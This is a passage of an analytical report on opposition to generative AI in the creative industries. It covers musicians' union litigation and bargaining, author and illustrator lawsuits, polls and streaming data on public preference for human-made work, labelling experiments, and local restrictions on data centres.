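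Warner has a reasonable textual argument on payment, since the clause sets the amount by reference to another agreement. The union's answer about streaming rates is less convincing, because those rates pay people who played on the track that the listener hears. But the complaint also makes a separate claim about information, and the duty to name the licensed recordings does not obviously depend on any rate. This claim may matter more than it looks, because the union can hardly judge what share to ask for without knowing what the labels sold and for how much. The licences are confidential, and the union bases most of its allegations about them on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but can't yet prove them.

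In August, the labels asked the court to dismiss the case. The union filed its opposition in September, and Judge Edgardo Ramos was then considering the motions, according to Houghton's *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (2026). If the judge lets the case proceed, the labels may have to disclose the licences.

### "Human Made, Human Paid" and the demands of the 1940s

The recording agreement expired on 31 January 2026, and the union and the record labels extended its rates to the end of July, according to the Toronto Musicians' Association's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement*. They met in Los Angeles in January and in New York in March, when the union held a rally in Times Square. The American Federation of Musicians' *AFM Rally for AI Protections & Fair Pay* (2026) gave the union's two priorities as protection from AI and better wages and benefits. On 20 October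 the union launched a public campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid", with a petition. Talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records resumed on 3 November, but the two sides do not appear to have reached an agreement by early December.

The American Federation of Musicians' campaign makes three demands, according to *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026). Musicians want the right to approve or refuse the use of their recordings for training or synthetic copies, credit when a developer trains on their work, and a share of the revenue. The union says in *Human Made Human Paid* (2026) that it is "not here to fight technology".

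In the 1940s Petrillo wanted a fee on every new record but, unlike the union today, did not ask for individual players to be able to veto a record's use or be credited on it. He wanted the money to go to musicians who had lost work to records, most of whom had never made one. The union now wants it to go to the people who played on the recordings. That should avoid the resentment that split the union in the 1950s, but a wedding band or theatre player who loses bookings to generated music would get nothing unless a label had licensed a record they played on.

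The methods differ even more. Petrillo ordered musicians to stop recording, while the 2026 petition looks more like the Music Defense League's coupons. The petition has a better chance than the coupons did, because the union is in contract talks with the companies it is addressing and can sue them under an existing contract. But a company does not need anyone's labour to license its old catalogue.

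Elsila (2026), an editor writing for the union's New York local, argues in *Musicians Take On A.I* that musicians have leverage because developers need millions of recordings and musicians could collectively withhold theirs. But the labels own the recordings, and musicians' only control over them comes from the contract they are trying to renegotiate. Needletime also depended on an alliance with the record companies, which lasted only while it suited the companies too.

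The AFM is also much weaker than it was. *We Need a Union*, an online petition by dissatisfied musicians, puts the union's membership at less than a seventh of its 1960s peak and complains that it has not organised independent labels. It also accuses the people who run the recording talks of believing that AI does not affect them. Most star performers are outside the union's reach. *In the age of generative AI*, by Werde, who directs a music business programme at Syracuse University, points out that American law classes recording artists as independent contractors, who generally cannot unionise. Werde also reports that the major labels often take shares in AI companies in exchange for licences.

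Individual performers may have another route. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that a label's copyright in a recording does not include the performer's right to control their own voice and identity. A class action against Suno is testing a version of this idea. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the country group The Chicks and 15 other acts joined the suit in November, alongside Jason Isbell and David Lowery, and that a judge refused to dismiss it. The suit concerns voiceprints and likenesses, so it will help singers more than a bass player whose playing listeners couldn't recognize.

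Universal and Sony are still suing Suno as well. Their original complaint listed 560 recordings. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they later tried to add about 61,000 more and, when the judge said those belonged in a parallel case, filed one on 18 September covering 60,202. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, whatever the actual loss, so the maximum for 60,202 recordings is about $9 billion. Suno may find it cheaper to buy a licence, in which case the session players would again have to ask the labels for a share.

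### Illustrators and authors in court

Illustrators own much of their work, so they can sue AI companies directly. In January 2023 Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz brought a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, whose image generators were trained on billions of pictures collected from the internet. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims that October but let the artists revise them. In August 2024 he allowed the central copyright claims to proceed, including the argument that the model contains copies of the artists' pictures in some form. At the start of 2026 the case had still not come to trial, the artists had won no payment, and the companies were still selling their services.

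Authors have won money by suing over AI. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use, and so was buying printed books and scanning them for training. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library.

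The case therefore depended on how the company had got the books. Alsup let it go ahead as a class action, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The maximum award, at $150,000 a book, would have been about $72 billion. The court approved the settlement provisionally in September 2025, and authors and publishers had until the spring of 2026 to claim. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not to stop training on books or to pay for future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys its copies may not have to do either.

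Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, took a different view of training. He ruled for Meta against another group of authors because they had not produced evidence of harm, but wrote that a flood of AI-generated books competing with human ones could often make such training unlawful. Petrillo made a similar argument about records displacing musicians. If higher courts adopt Chhabria's view, artists and authors would have a claim over training that does not depend on piracy. If they adopt Alsup's, the settlement will probably remain a one-off payment for past misconduct.

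### Artists who refuse to use AI or feed it

Some artists resist without a union or a lawyer. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, including illustrators, fan-fiction writers and a textile artist. Eight never used generative AI, and six used it rarely. Nine disliked it, most of them strongly, and two liked it. Many said that making art was a way of being part of a community, and objected that AI companies took from that community without belonging to it. The researchers recruited through social media, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to volunteer.

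The study also describes tactics that other artists have used. In a data strike, people delete or withhold their work so that nobody can train on it, as some fan-fiction writers have done by taking their stories off public websites. In data poisoning, people publish material meant to spoil the training, and other fan-fiction writers have posted sexually explicit stories to do this. Computer scientists have built tools that visual artists can apply to their pictures before posting them. These tactics may protect an individual's new work, but they can't protect work that a system has already learned from. Artists who take their work offline also lose readers and customers.

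Refusal is hard to keep up when clients expect faster work. For *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), Meng, Chen and colleagues held yearly interviews with 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, 13 of whom took part every year. In 2021 several were playing with early AI tools. By 2022, when AI pictures had spread across social media, many called them garbage, and one painter who had been curious the year before now found them "shallow, soulless". Between 2022 and 2024 a number of painters started using AI for backgrounds, reference pictures and rough drafts to show clients. By 2025 some had chosen stages of the work they would always do themselves, such as the final pass, while others still refused to use AI or struggled to see what role was left for them.

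The study is better evidence of change than a single survey because it followed the same people for five years, but the group was small and from one country, and the software improved enormously over the period. The painters' choices resemble those of nineteenth-century artists who disparaged photography but worked from photographs in the studio. These choices also suggest that the number of artists who use AI is a poor measure of how many approve of it.

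### How the results compare with earlier campaigns

No campaign has stopped companies from using generative AI, and none has clearly delayed it. The actors' rule on synthetic performers might delay their use, but studios were barely using them when they agreed to the rule. The unions have won changes to their contract terms, and the authors have won a payment for past copying that does not change AI training.

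| Campaign | Control point | Legal title | Leakage | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters and actors, 2023 and 2026 | Strong | None, since studios own the films | Low | Changed terms: consent, pay, limits on synthetic performers |
| Video game performers, 2024–25 | Fairly strong | None | Moderate | Changed terms: consent and disclosure |
| Singers' contract with the record labels, 2024 | Moderate | Partial, through rights in their voices | High, to companies that did not sign | Changed terms: consent, and a fund for synthetic vocals |
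| AFM and the record labels, 2026 | Weak | Labels hold it; the union claims a contractual share | High | Nothing yet |
| Performers' class action against Suno | None | Disputed | – | Nothing yet |
| Illustrators against image generators | None | Held by the artists, but its reach is disputed | – | Nothing yet |
| Authors against Anthropic | None | Strong over pirated copies, weak over training | – | Payment for past copying, training unchanged |
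| Artists who withhold their work | Weak | Held by many of them | High | No measurable change |

The actors' results fit the older pattern well. They had something studios could not easily replace, their unions were fairly united, and their demands would cost studios little. Studios were not yet using synthetic performers, so they had little reason to fight over them, and nobody knows how well the actors' rules will hold up when replacing people saves substantial money. Theatre owners in the 1920s similarly had nothing to gain from dismissing their orchestras until sound film arrived.

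Unlike the older campaigns, the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic won a large payment for past copying through the courts. American composers lost in the Supreme Court in 1908 and had to go to Congress, and bandleaders lost in 1940. The authors could sue successfully because Anthropic had made copies that the law already prohibited, and because a class action let hundreds of thousands of them press a single claim without organising anything themselves.

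The musicians' best chance may be to cooperate with the singers. Record companies got around the AFM's 1942 recording ban by using choirs to accompany singers, who were not AFM members. SAG-AFTRA's contract for singers now ends on 31 December 2026, and the AFM's agreement with the same labels has already expired, so the two unions could bargain together and jointly refuse to record. The labels could still turn to independent artists or to the music generators they have begun to license.

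## What polls, listening data and labelling experiments show about public preference

A record company that replaced its musicians with a music generator would still need listeners. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians hoped the public would refuse recorded music in cinemas. Three million people signed its coupons, but cinema ticket sales kept rising. Americans today are wary of AI, and most people in surveys about AI music want to know when they are hearing it, but there is much less evidence that they would stop listening.

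Polls measure stated preference, or what people say they want. Streaming figures measure revealed preference, or what people choose, though only from what a company shows them. Experimenters can isolate the effect of a label by showing people identical works with different labels, but their volunteers rarely pay for anything.

### American opinion and American use

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought it too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 per cent answered "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The result seems solid, because Pew Research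 Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has almost the same figure, 63 per cent, from a February poll that also let people answer that they were not sure. Sixteen per cent chose this, but they seem to be people who would otherwise have answered "about right" or "too slowly".

The share of Americans who like AI depends heavily on the question asked. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and leaves out polls of online volunteers, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did. The table gives three of the five surveys.

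| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults interviewed | Subject of the question | Worried answer | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% more harm | 34% more good |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

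Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. Quinnipiac apparently offered no middle answer, and nearly four times as many people took the favourable side as in Pew's poll. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present effect on society mixed, 35 per cent called it negative and 10 per cent positive. So perhaps a third of Americans lean towards AI when they have no middle answer to choose, and more lean against it however the question is asked.

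Quinnipiac asked another question on the subject in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Roser treats the combined 73 per cent as the share who believe there is such a risk. That may be slightly too high, since someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be somewhat concerned about it.

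Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI came in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that 37 per cent were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023. The figure has stayed within two points of 52 per cent since.

Meanwhile, many more people started using AI. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who used AI for personal activities every day rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it for that purpose fell from 51 to 38 per cent. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about one adult in four was using a chatbot every day by early 2026.

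People who use chatbots but tell pollsters they want AI development slowed are not necessarily hypocrites. Most of the poll questions are about what the country should do, and nobody can slow AI development by closing a chatbot. A cinema-goer in 1930 who missed the orchestra was in a similar position, because one person staying away would not have brought it back. The polls are therefore a better guide to how people might vote than to what they will buy. The questions are also mostly about jobs, safety and society, so somebody who fears for human survival may have no objection to a generated song.

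### Differences between countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Familiarity does not seem to explain the difference, since wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

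Opinion about AI music also varies by country. The French streaming service Deezer pays the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries each year. In the second edition, which Deezer (2026) published in November, 61 per cent of Brazilians agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35 per cent across all eight countries. In the United States, 37 per cent agreed, down 17 points in a year. The French were the keenest on labelling AI music and the most worried about a loss of creativity. In Japan, 46 per cent said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music, compared with 32 per cent overall.

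A campaign against AI music can lose some of its effect because AI companies and streaming services sell in many countries, so a song that Americans avoid can still earn money in Brazil.

### What listeners say about AI music

In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted labels on AI music, including music that people had made with some help from AI. Among streaming users, 72 per cent wanted to know when a service recommended a fully AI-generated track, but only 41 per cent wanted to filter such tracks out. Sixty-one per cent would listen to one at least once out of curiosity.

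People also care how much of the work a machine does. Fifty-four per cent of respondents thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to make a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent thought it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one.

Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music declined between May and November 2025, mainly among people whose views went from positive to negative. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

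Deezer has a commercial interest in its results because it licenses AI detection software and presents itself as the service that labels AI music. Its 2025 survey was online, covered only people aged 18 to 65, and used quotas to match each country's population, a weaker method than the random recruitment that Roser required. Asking for a label also requires no sacrifice, much like mailing a coupon to the Music Defense League.

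### What Deezer's streaming figures measure

Deezer scans the tracks it receives for usually inaudible traces left by music generators. Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* gives the company's figures for 2025, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) extends them to June 2026. The April 2025 share comes from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and the April 2026 figures come from Michigan Public.

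| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks uploaded each day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% |
| April 2026 | – | 44% | Under 3% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1 to 3% |

AI music makes up half of the tracks uploaded to streaming services and almost none of the plays, but this doesn't show that listeners have rejected it. Uploads count only new tracks, while plays include older songs, and most new songs by human beginners also get few plays. A fairer test would compare plays of new AI tracks with plays of new human tracks by equally unknown artists.

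Most streams of AI tracks come from bots. Streaming services pay royalties out of a limited pool, so a fraudster who uploads songs and has bots play them leaves less for everyone else. Generators suit this fraud because they supply thousands of songs cheaply, and the fraudster can spread the plays so thinly that no single track looks suspicious. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks make up roughly 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams, or a little more, since 85 per cent is the company's upper figure.

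Deezer's own policy reduces genuine plays of AI music. Since early 2025 it has kept the AI tracks it detects out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded 42 million by August 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Listeners can still find these tracks by searching or following a link. Deezer credits the exclusion for AI music's low share of streams. If so, that share is weak evidence of what people would choose if recommendations treated all songs alike.

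Playlists that people bring to Deezer from other services give some idea of what happens without the exclusion. In October 2026 more than 53,000 new subscribers transferred playlists, and nearly 57 per cent of them had at least one fully AI-generated track. In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. Deezer presents this as a gap between what listeners think and what is there, but the two figures come from different groups of people, and one track in a large collection is little evidence of a taste for AI music.

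Some of those tracks may also be false alarms. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a library of 1,000 human recordings would have almost a one in ten chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged track, although Deezer tries to reduce errors by tagging whole albums. But false alarms are unlikely to account for most of the 57 per cent, so many people probably keep generated songs without knowing it.

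A few AI acts have drawn large audiences elsewhere. Pons and colleagues report that The Velvet Sundown, a pop-rock project whose makers called it a provocation about authorship, got millions of streams on Spotify in 2025. That total doesn't show how many listeners knew the music was AI-generated, or how many listened because of the controversy.

### Whether people can recognise AI work

Listeners can only avoid AI music if they recognise it. In Deezer's (2025) survey, Ipsos played 9,000 people three tracks in October 2025, two generated and one real, and asked which were fully AI-generated. Ninety-seven per cent failed, and Deezer announced that people could not tell the difference.

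Only 3 per cent of listeners passed the test. If passing meant getting all three tracks right, that is worse than random guessing, which would succeed one time in eight, or about 12 per cent of the time. Perhaps most listeners assumed that a song was made by humans unless it sounded wrong, or perhaps one of the tracks was particularly misleading. With only three tracks, a single one could have decided the result, so the test shows that these recordings fooled people but not how often AI music does.

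In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a picture test with far more works, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI. The 11,123 participants judged whether a human or AI had made them, and the median score was 60 per cent. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers, including each person's favourite picture.

When people couldn't see who had made each picture, those most negative about AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent among the most positive. Choosing at random would have produced 52 per cent, so a strong dislike of AI art moved people's choices only slightly.

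People also tended to think that a human had made their favourite picture. They judged it human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 per cent of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues put the gap at 22.1 percentage points. People may take beauty as a sign of a human maker, or they may enjoy a picture more because they already think a human made it. The test cannot separate these explanations, because people named a favourite only after judging all the pictures.

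The blog's readers are not a cross-section of the public, and the AI pictures were probably better than most because they came from people who make AI art. But Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on poetry. They had 230 people rate ten poems, half of them by AI, before saying who had written each. The AI poems received higher ratings. For each extra point readers gave a poem on the seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to attribute it to a human.

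In *An Eye for AI*, viewers correctly identified whether a human or AI had made an artwork 53.51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and often mistook digital art by humans for AI. If people avoided anything that looked like AI, they would also avoid the work of some human illustrators.

### What a label changes

Most laboratory studies tell people, truthfully or not, whether a person or an AI made a work, and measure how much that changes their opinion of it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by the AI model GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones. The labels shifted judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of the supposedly human text. This is a fairly small effect (Cohen's h of 0.28, where 0.2 is usually considered small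 and 0.5 medium). Thirteen AI models given the same task favoured the text labelled as human by 34.3 points, possibly because they had learned the bias from human writing.

PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes an experiment in which people saw two AI-made paintings, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. They felt less awe at the one labelled as AI-made, but the whole difference came from people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human.

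de Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how much people liked a work or felt moved by it, across 27 studies, and a moderate one on how much meaning and skill they found in it, across 26. The results varied a great deal. According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries.

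De Rooij told Dolan that resistance to AI might be transitional, as it was with photography. An age difference at one moment is weak evidence for this, because today's young people may come to care more about human authorship as they get older. Young people also have broader worries about AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Generation Z was the most pessimistic group about jobs. Evidence on writing also suggests that resistance may last. Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a bias that researchers found very hard to remove.

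A larger meta-analysis of consumer reactions to AI in all kinds of products and services combines 172 studies of 76,142 people. Its analysis file, *Descriptive Statistics*, puts the average penalty for AI at 0.21 standard deviations, so the typical person judging something with an AI label was about as favourable as somebody at the 42nd percentile of those judging a human alternative. The penalty was 0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle, 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019, and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. But results varied so widely between studies that a new one could plausibly find a large penalty or a large preference for AI.

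The same data support the distinction Deezer's respondents made. The penalty was 0.28 when AI worked largely on its own. When its role was limited, the penalty was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Disclosure may therefore do little harm to a musician who uses AI to master a track, but more to a company selling wholly generated songs.

Few of these studies tested anything like a purchase. Only 52 of the 440 results came from experiments in which people's choices had real consequences for them, such as winning or losing money. The penalty was 0.16 in those results and 0.14 in the 67 results that measured behaviour. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero or to show that people act less on the label than they say they would.

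Ratings may also understate how much people prefer human art when they can choose. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) describes two experiments, one with 250 people who used rating scales and one with 102 people who chose between two works. The results conflicted, and the preference for human art showed up clearly only when people had to choose. Streaming is closer to the second experiment because listeners can always choose another song.

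### What it costs to avoid AI

In 1930, people who wanted to avoid canned music usually had to give up talking pictures. A streaming subscriber who avoids AI songs gives up very little, because the same monthly fee covers millions of human recordings. Even a mild preference for human music could therefore reduce the audience for AI music, provided listeners knew which songs were made with AI.

In October 2026 Deezer announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from search results. The share of subscribers who turn it on will be better evidence of public preference than the 41 per cent who say they want a filter. It will probably understate the dislike of AI music, though, because many people never change a setting, and Deezer's recommendations already leave AI out.

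Audiences have much less choice over the picture on a book cover or the music behind a television scene. A publisher or producer picks it, and few people would refuse a novel because of its jacket. The producer also keeps any money saved by using AI. Labelling experiments leave this saving out, since volunteers judge the works without seeing what each one cost to make. Magazine readers complained about halftones in the 1890s, but publishers kept buying them because they were so much cheaper than engravings. A producer who saves as much by using AI can still profit after losing some goodwill, and may not lose any where no law requires a label.

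## Where public opposition has restricted the deployment of AI

Audiences often cannot avoid AI-made work, but a shop can decline to sell it, a prize can exclude it and a legislature can regulate how producers make it. Since 2024, shops, prizes and legislatures have all restricted some use of AI, as have hundreds of American towns and counties that have turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers where AI companies train and run their systems. Most objectors could not impose such restrictions themselves, so they had to persuade someone who could, and what they won depended a great deal on whom they had to persuade.

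### Bandcamp, Steam and the Academy Awards

Bandcamp, a website where fans buy music directly from musicians, banned AI music in January 2026. According to Rolling Stone UK, the company does not accept tracks that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part" and wants fans to have "confidence that the music they find on Bandcamp was created by humans". The ban probably cost Bandcamp little revenue. The company takes a share of each sale, and its customers come to support particular musicians, so it stood to gain little from large numbers of generated songs and could have lost paying customers by accepting them.

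Bandcamp's ban on AI music will be hard to enforce. The company asked listeners to report tracks that seem to rely heavily on generative AI (MusicRadar, 2026). The law firm CMS doubts that reports and manual review will be enough, and cites Deezer's listening test. Listeners will presumably report some human musicians too. The ban may still deter people who upload songs in bulk, since they can easily move to other services, but their songs will then appear there instead.

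Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has loosened its restrictions on AI. In 2023 its owner, Valve, rejected some games with AI-made art because it could not tell whether the developers had the rights to the art. Since January 2024 it has accepted most such games, provided that developers disclose the AI content to customers. Valve's worry about copyright explains this change better than pressure from players does. The games company Totally Human Media found that about one new game in five carried a disclosure by the summer of 2025, so the requirement does not seem to deter developers much. In January 2026 Valve told developers that they need not disclose tools that only speed up their own work, such as coding assistants.

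The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, announced in April 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances. A year later, it limited the acting awards to roles that people performed with their consent and required that people write the screenplays. Woodbridge and O'Hare list this rule and a disclosure standard at Cannes among the decisions that will shape creative work, though they report that the Sundance festival responded by starting to teach filmmakers about AI. The Oscar rule matters only to producers who want an Oscar. It is also doubtful that the Academy counts as an outside body, because its members work in film and actors are its largest branch.

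### The reaction to Tilly Norwood

Actors were also the main objectors to Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer that the company Particle6 presented in Zurich in September 2025. Particle6 said that talent agencies were already discussing whether to represent the character. SAG-AFTRA condemned the character within 48 hours. Equity, the British actors' union, soon did the same, along with Whoopi Goldberg, Emily Blunt and other well-known performers.

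The heads of two large talent agencies, Gersh and WME, said they would not sign Tilly Norwood, a computer-made character owned by Particle6. Agencies depend on commissions from actors, so they had good reason to listen to them. But Particle6 can offer the character to any producer without an agent. The studios' promises in the 2026 actors' contract, which actors won by bargaining, are a more serious obstacle. Some of the public certainly disliked the idea of a computer-made star, but whether people would have stayed away from a film starring the character was never tested.

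### The British copyright consultation

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It asked the public to choose between this and alternatives that included leaving the law alone and requiring licences in all cases. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that the government received 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through the online portal. Of those who used the portal, 88 per cent wanted licences in all cases and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option.

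These figures are better evidence of how well creative workers organised than of British public opinion, which they measure poorly because anyone could reply and people who earn a living from copyright had the most reason to. In February 2025 more than a thousand musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest against the proposal. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led several attempts to make AI companies disclose which works they had used. The Commons rejected them, but the law that Parliament passed that June required ministers to report on copyright and AI within nine months.

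When ministers published the report in March 2026, they said they no longer had a preferred option. They did not require licences either, so the law did not change.

British musicians and writers, unlike American composers in 1906, already had the law on their side and only needed to stop ministers from changing it.

The victory is limited, though, because developers can train their models in other countries. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training when it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 a High Court judge ruled that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. On that reasoning, a company can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, much as library music publishers recorded in Cologne and sold to British television.

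### Laws on digital replicas and "nudification" apps

American performers have had more success with laws against unauthorised copies of themselves. In 2024 Tennessee's legislature unanimously passed the ELVIS Act, which protects a person's voice as well as their name and picture. The state's music industry had asked for the law. Later that year California passed two laws that SAG-AFTRA supported. One makes a contract clause unenforceable if it is vague, lets a producer use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person, and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the performer. The other requires consent from a dead performer's estate to use a digital replica of them. In December 2025 New York went beyond replicas and required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, though advertisers may still use them.

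The choice was easy for legislators in most of these cases because studios had already agreed in their union contracts to get actors' consent for digital replicas. Many voters who have never thought about actors' pay are also afraid of fraudsters imitating a relative's voice.

Creative workers played a much smaller part in the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Pressure for it grew after January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, spread sexualised pictures of real women and some children. Opponents of the apps included victims, child-protection groups and politicians of most parties, and hardly anyone defended the apps in public.

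Public anger was enough to get this one use banned, but the same amendment to the EU's AI Act mostly gave businesses more time. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### How many data centres opponents have stopped

A company can release a music generator without asking anyone, but it needs permission to build a data centre, usually through rezoning or a permit from a local council. It often needs a new power line as well. Residents who oppose a project can therefore object at a public hearing, where officials have the authority to reject it.

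The most widely quoted counts of blocked and delayed data center projects come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs. It compiles them from local news, government filings, petitions and social media, according to its *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. It counts a project as blocked if authorities refused a permit or the developer withdrew in response to opposition, and as delayed if opponents or regulators disrupted its timetable while the developer kept seeking approval.

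| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion | 142 |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and Fortune (2026), and those for the following quarter from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The count of 142 groups covered only 28 states, so some of the growth reflects a wider search. But Fortune reports 396 groups at the end of 2025, so the number roughly doubled in the next three months.

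These sums include data centres that may still be built. Only $18 billion of the first $64 billion was blocked, including $14 billion for a single project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024 after residents objected, but in August it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the first one as blocked. Nearly four fifths of the blocked total may therefore be a project that only moved a short distance. The delayed projects include one in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials approved by three votes to two in October 2024. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming every delay on opposition, since power supplies, regulation and the market also hold projects up.

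Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched 2,191 data center projects with records of local restrictions. By October 2026, local governments in 445 counties had adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them that year. Construction had started on 16 per cent of projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 per cent of other projects.

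Most of that gap is probably due to timing. Of the 110 projects under early restrictions, 86 were not announced until 2026, so developers had had little time to start building them. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points, with a margin of error wide enough to include no effect. Some restrictions also came too late to matter, since developers had dropped ten of the 24 cancelled restricted projects before the county acted.

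Many restrictions do not affect the project that provoked them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centres for 180 days in March 2026 but let two projects that were already seeking permits continue. Restrictions may do more to keep future projects away. More than half of the 445 counties had no recorded project when they acted, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives examples such as Independence County, Arkansas, which imposed a moratorium until 2031 because of its limited water supply. A developer choosing between sites will probably avoid such a place but may build in the next county, since the companies need computing capacity and care much less about where it is. The same kind of leakage defeated the British library music embargo, though moving elsewhere becomes harder as more places refuse data centres.

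### Votes and statewide pauses

Voters have opposed data centres even more than councils have. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for several kinds of development. Miklian counts 42 defeats for the industry in 42 questions, apparently because that list includes only questions specifically about data centres. The median vote for the restrictive side was 77 per cent, and about three quarters of the places had voted for Donald Trump in 2024.

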